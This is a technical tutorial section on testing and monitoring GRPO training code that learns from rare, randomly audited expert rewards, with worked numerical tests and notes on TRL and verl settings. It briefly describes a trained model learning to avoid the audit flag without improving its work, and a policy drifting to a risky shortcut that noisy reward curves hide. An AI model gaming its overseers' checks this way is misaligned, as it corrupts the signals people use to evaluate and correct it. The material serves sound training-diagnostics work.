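*Range-GRPO* (2026) uses scarce expert labels to measure how reliable an automatic judge's grades are, then trains on ranges of plausible rewards for unlabelled completions. This requires fewer expert labels, but a judge calibrated on earlier completions can become unreliable as the model changes, so the developer would still need to audit some new completions at random.

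## Testing the implementation and watching the training run

A developer can check a training program for most of these faults before an expert reads any completions. The developer makes up rewards and runs the program's own code for turning rewards into updates on a policy small enough that its true gradient has a formula. Averaged over many random audits, the updates should point in the same direction as the true gradient.

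### A test with a known answer

The two behaviours from the earlier coding example make a good test: shortcut A (+1 with probability 0.95, otherwise −100) and careful method B (+1 with probability 0.6, otherwise −0.1). The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing A, and starts with both behaviours equally likely. The score is then 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the true gradient is 0.25 × (−4.05 − 0.56) = −1.15. Each group has eight completions, one of which is audited at random:

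```
for divide in (False, True):
    total = 0
    repeat N times:
        behaviour = 8 draws of A or B, each with probability 1/2
        J = one of the 8 completions, chosen at random
        Y = [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0]
        Y[J] = 8 * draw_reward(behaviour[J])      # audit probability 1/8
        adv = trainer_advantages(Y, divide)       # the program's own code
        score = +0.5 for each A, -0.5 for each B
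        total += mean(adv * score)
    print(total / N)                              # true gradient: -1.15
```

With centring alone, the average is −1.01, the expected seven eighths of the true gradient. With division by the group standard deviation it is +0.06, which reproduces the earlier reversal. The four possible verdicts contribute as follows:

| Audited completion | Probability | Average update, centred | Average update, divided |
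|---|---|---|---|
| A, success | 0.475 | +0.44 | +0.17 |
| A, data destroyed | 0.025 | −43.75 | −0.17 |
| B, success | 0.300 | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| B, slight delay | 0.200 | +0.04 | +0.17 |

Nearly all of the correct answer comes from a verdict that occurs once in 40 groups. A simulation of 100 groups has an 8% chance of containing no such verdict, and would then probably give the wrong sign even if the code is correct. With 100,000 groups, the standard error of the centred average is about 0.02. The developer can also avoid the noise by listing every case. Only the audited behaviour, its verdict and the number of A's among the other seven completions matter, so there are 2 × 2 × 8 = 32 cases.

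The test should call the program's own advantage code, because a fresh copy of the formula would not contain the program's mistakes. In verl, an open-source training library from ByteDance, this code is a separate function that the test can call directly. In TRL, Hugging Face's library, it is part of a longer routine, so it is easier to supply the invented rewards through a custom reward function and read the advantages from the saved logs.

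### Variations that expose other faults

A correct sign is not enough, so the developer should change one thing at a time:

- **Severity.** Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 should change the centred average from −1.01 to −10.85. If the code divides by the group standard deviation, the average stays at +0.06.
- **Fill value.** Starting every completion from 0.5 and applying a weighted correction should leave the average at −1.01.
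- **Audit probability.** Auditing A at 20% and B at 5%, with independent draws and the matching weights, should also leave it at −1.01.
- **Length.** This needs three equally likely behaviours: a short right answer, a short wrong one and a wrong one 16 times as long. The true gradient lowers both wrong answers equally. Under GRPO's rule of averaging within each completion, the update lowers the short one 3.5 times as much as the long one.

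For the length test, the first token can select the behaviour, and the policy can emit filler with probability 1 for the remaining tokens. The reference gradient comes from the plain loss in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, which sums the log-probabilities of each completion's tokens, multiplies that sum by the completion's advantage and averages over completions.

The test should also include any cap on the gradient's size. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation lists a default maximum gradient norm of 1. If each update in the A and B test uses one group, applying this cap changes the centred average from −1.01 to +0.06, because it shrinks an update of about −44 to −1 but leaves the small updates from successes unchanged. Spreading the audits over a larger batch weakens the effect, but in this toy policy a single disaster still pushes the gradient over the cap in a batch of 1,024 completions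 with 1% audits. A real model has a different gradient scale, so the developer has to measure how often the cap takes effect.

The last rehearsal uses real completions from a task with an answer key. The developer grades one batch in full, then repeatedly hides all but a random 1% of the grades and recomputes the advantages. When rewards are 0 or 1, each completion's centred advantage, averaged over 100,000 draws, should be within about 0.03 of its value under full grading. The completions stay fixed, so the rehearsal needs no gradients and runs in minutes on an ordinary computer.

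### Settings in TRL and verl

The defaults in TRL and verl suit groups in which every completion is graded. The TRL column below is based on a 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* and the development documentation published while v1.6.0 was the stable release. The verl column is based on the code verl publishes as "latest". Since defaults change, a developer should record the exact version with each run.

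| Setting | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Default divisor | Group standard deviation (`scale_rewards="group"`) | Group standard deviation (`norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo=True`) |
| Centring alone | `scale_rewards="none"` | `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo=False` |
| Constant added to the divisor | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Default loss average | All tokens in the global batch (`loss_type="dapo"`) | All tokens (`"token-mean"`) |
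| Fixed constant | `loss_type="dr_grpo"` | `"seq-mean-token-sum-norm"` |
| Missing reward | 0, unless another reward function supplies a value | No special treatment |

Both libraries use the sample standard deviation, so the A and B test gives +0.054 instead of +0.058 with their default divisor.

Missing rewards are the most likely source of confusion. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the trainer ignores a reward function that returns `None`. This is accurate when several functions score the same completion, because the code adds up whichever values exist. But if the expert's verdict is the only reward, an unaudited completion has no values to add, so its total is 0, which is plain zero fill. The trainer prints a warning and continues.

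The same behaviour is convenient for a proxy with weighted corrections. If one reward function returns the proxy $h_i$ for every completion, and another returns $(R_i - h_i)/p_i$ for audited completions and `None` for the rest, their sum is the correct entry.

TRL's option for normalising each reward separately, `normalize_then_sum`, breaks this arrangement. It averages each reward over only the values that exist, so a lone correction equals that mean and contributes exactly zero. The option also ignores `scale_rewards` and always divides by a batch standard deviation at the end.

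Unless the developer sets `loss_scale_factor`, verl divides the loss by the width of the padded batch. This divisor is meant to be fixed, but it can change if the program pads each batch to its longest completion. The Dr. GRPO recipe in verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* turns off the reference-model penalty.

Completion length can also affect the advantage through the standard deviation used to normalize it. For REINFORCE++ with a group baseline, verl computes the batch statistics over tokens, not completions. In the earlier batch with one verdict of −100 and one of +1, the completion with the −100 verdict has an advantage of about −30 if it has 500 tokens, like the others. If it has 8,000 tokens, it raises the standard deviation, and its advantage shrinks to about −8 before any loss averaging.

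A method's name doesn't reliably indicate these settings. In the AReaL library, the configuration table in inclusionAI's *grpo series* lists GRPO with both the mean and the standard deviation taken over the batch instead of the group. In TRL, `loss_type="dapo"` selects only DAPO's token average, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists dynamic sampling as unsupported.

### Groups with a single reward

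A developer who leaves unaudited completions out will often pass a single reward to the standard deviation function. The sample variance divides by $n-1$, so for one reward it is

$$\frac{(R-R)^2}{1-1} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

PyTorch, the library on which TRL and verl run, uses this formula by default. The standard deviation of a single value is therefore `nan`, the code for an undefined number, as a user found in the forum thread *Std of single element tensor is nan*. Adding 0.0001 to the divisor doesn't help, because `nan` plus any number is still `nan`. One `nan` advantage makes the whole batch's loss `nan`, and the next update can then turn the model's parameters into `nan`.

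A NumPy prototype can hide the problem because NumPy divides by $n$ by default, so the standard deviation of a single reward is 0. The advantage is then 0 divided by a small constant, which is 0. The prototype runs without errors but discards the verdict, whereas the PyTorch version crashes or corrupts the model.

In verl, the standard GRPO function sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 when a group has only one reward, so the advantage is the raw reward. If unaudited completions are left out, a lone verdict of −100 has an advantage of −100. If the expert also reads a second completion and gives it +1, the first verdict's advantage becomes −0.71, which reduces its effect by a factor of 141.

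The library's two versions of RLOO also treat a lone reward differently. The ordinary version keeps it at full size, while the faster vectorised version sets its advantage to zero. A developer who switches to the faster version to save time would therefore stop most audits from affecting training. The test suite should include groups with zero, one and two audits for whichever function the run will use.

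### Token averages taken in pieces

Training programs usually split a batch between devices, or into microbatches processed one after another to save memory. If the program averages the loss over the tokens in each piece and then averages those results, tokens in pieces with few tokens get too much weight.

Suppose the program splits the earlier group, with its 8,000-token audited failure and seven 500-token completions, into two halves of four. The half with the failure has 9,500 tokens and the other has 2,000:

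| How the program averages | Weight of each token in the failure | Weight of each token in the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Once over all 11,500 tokens | 1/11,500 | 1/11,500 |
| Separately in each half | 1/19,000 | 1/4,000 |
| Separately for each completion | 1/64,000 | 1/4,000 |

Splitting the group in half reduces the failure's weight to 61% of its proper value and multiplies the weight of the four completions in the other half by 2.9. With one completion per piece, token averaging becomes GRPO's original rule. The weights also depend on which completions share a piece, so reshuffling can change how much the same verdict counts.

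The remedy is to sum the token losses across all pieces and divide once by the total number of tokens. TRL's `"dapo"` setting does this, but its `"bnpo"` setting divides by the tokens in the local batch, and Hugging Face warns that results may vary with the size of that batch. In verl, the averaging function stops with an error if it runs on several devices without a global token count. On a single device without that count, it raises no error and counts only the tokens in the piece it receives. A simple test is to compute the gradient of one batch whole and again in pieces, using completions of very different lengths. The two gradients should agree to within rounding error.

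### What to log

Some faults appear only during training, for instance when completions grow longer or a filter starts to remove audited groups. These five measurements catch most of them. The expected values assume a 1% audit rate, groups of eight and centring alone:

| Measurement | Expected pattern | Signs of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with an audit | 7.7%, or about ten in 128 | Persistently fewer: verdicts are getting lost. More: follow-up audits have entered the random sample |
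| Audited groups dropped | None whose recorded rewards differ | Audited failures disappear although the fill value is above zero: the filter looks for successes |
| Advantage against raw audited reward | A straight line for each audit probability | Two levels, near ±2.5 or ±2.65: group division. A slope that changes between batches: batch division. All zeros: each verdict is compared with itself |
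| Loss weight per token against length | Flat with a fixed constant | Falling as 1/length: averaging within completions. Different weights for equal lengths in one batch: separate token averages |
| Share of the audit's effect on unaudited completions | Half with a group mean, none with a proxy-only baseline | Well above half: the audited completion has lost weight |

For the last measurement, the developer computes the advantages with and without the audit corrections, multiplies each difference by the completion's loss weight, and adds up the absolute values. The share is one half under ordinary centring because the change to the audited completion's advantage balances the changes to the other seven. With GRPO's length rule and the 8,000-token failure above, it rises to 94%. Advantages in groups without an audit should not change. If they do, the program is probably subtracting a batch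 mean.

The recorded audit probabilities need a separate check. If they are correct, the average of $Z_i/p_i$ over all completions, audited or not, should be 1, apart from chance variation. That variation is typically about 0.3 in a single batch of 1,024 completions and 0.03 over 100 batches. Computing the average separately for short and long completions, or for flagged and unflagged ones, shows whether the probabilities are wrong for one kind.

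A verdict can also affect the advantage calculation even though its completion is excluded from the loss. TRL's suggested DAPO settings exclude completions cut off at the length limit. Their verdicts still change the group mean, so an audited failure that hits the limit raises the probability of the other completions in its group without lowering its own. When TRL generates text with vLLM, a separate program for fast generation, it also by default excludes any completion whose probability under the training code is more than three times its probability under vLLM. This ratio is a product over tokens, so small discrepancies can add up, especially in long completions. The developer should therefore count, by length, the audited completions that still have a nonzero loss weight.

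TRL can save most of the necessary data. A reward function can add columns for the raw verdict, the audit probability and whether the completion was audited. With `log_completions` turned on, the trainer saves these columns next to each completion's advantage.

Some of its built-in metrics are easy to misread. `frac_reward_zero_std` usually measures the share of completions in groups with equal rewards, and a value above 0.92 is normal when audits are rare. With the batch divisor, however, the code checks whether the standard deviation of the whole batch is zero, so the metric is either 0 or 1 for each batch. `reward_std` is now the standard deviation over the full batch. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defined it as the average standard deviation within groups. For the batch with verdicts of −100 and +1, the current definition gives 3.1 and the older one gives 0.28.

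### Faults that the average reward misses

Most developers watch the average recorded reward, which is very noisy when audits are rare. If the model is right 90% of the time, the weighted average over 1,024 completions has an expected value of 0.9 and a standard error of 0.3. Reducing that error to 0.03 requires averaging about 100 batches.

The curve can also improve while the model gets worse. Suppose training has led the model to always use shortcut A, and the expert audits ten completions per batch. In 60% of batches, the expert sees no disaster and the average verdict is +1, compared with a long-run average of 0.56 for method B. Most of the other batches contain one disaster and average −9.1. A developer who plots the median, or cuts off extreme values to make the graph readable, sees a clear improvement. Plotting the number of severe verdicts separately keeps the disasters visible.

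An unweighted average of the verdicts is misleading when experts audit suspicious outputs more often. In the earlier example, experts check 5% of flagged outputs, which have an average reward of 0.2, and 1% of the rest, which average 0.8. If a tenth of outputs are flagged, the true average is 0.74 but the average verdict is 0.59. A training curve of the average verdict would rise if the model learned to avoid the flag without improving its work.

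Errors in averaging the loss don't directly affect the reward curve, because the program records rewards before it applies the loss weights. A long failure and a short one lower the curve equally, even if the update penalises the long one a sixteenth as much per token. The first visible symptom may be a growing gap in length between successes and failures, so the developer should plot the lengths of audited successes and failures separately, weighting each audit by $1/p_i$.
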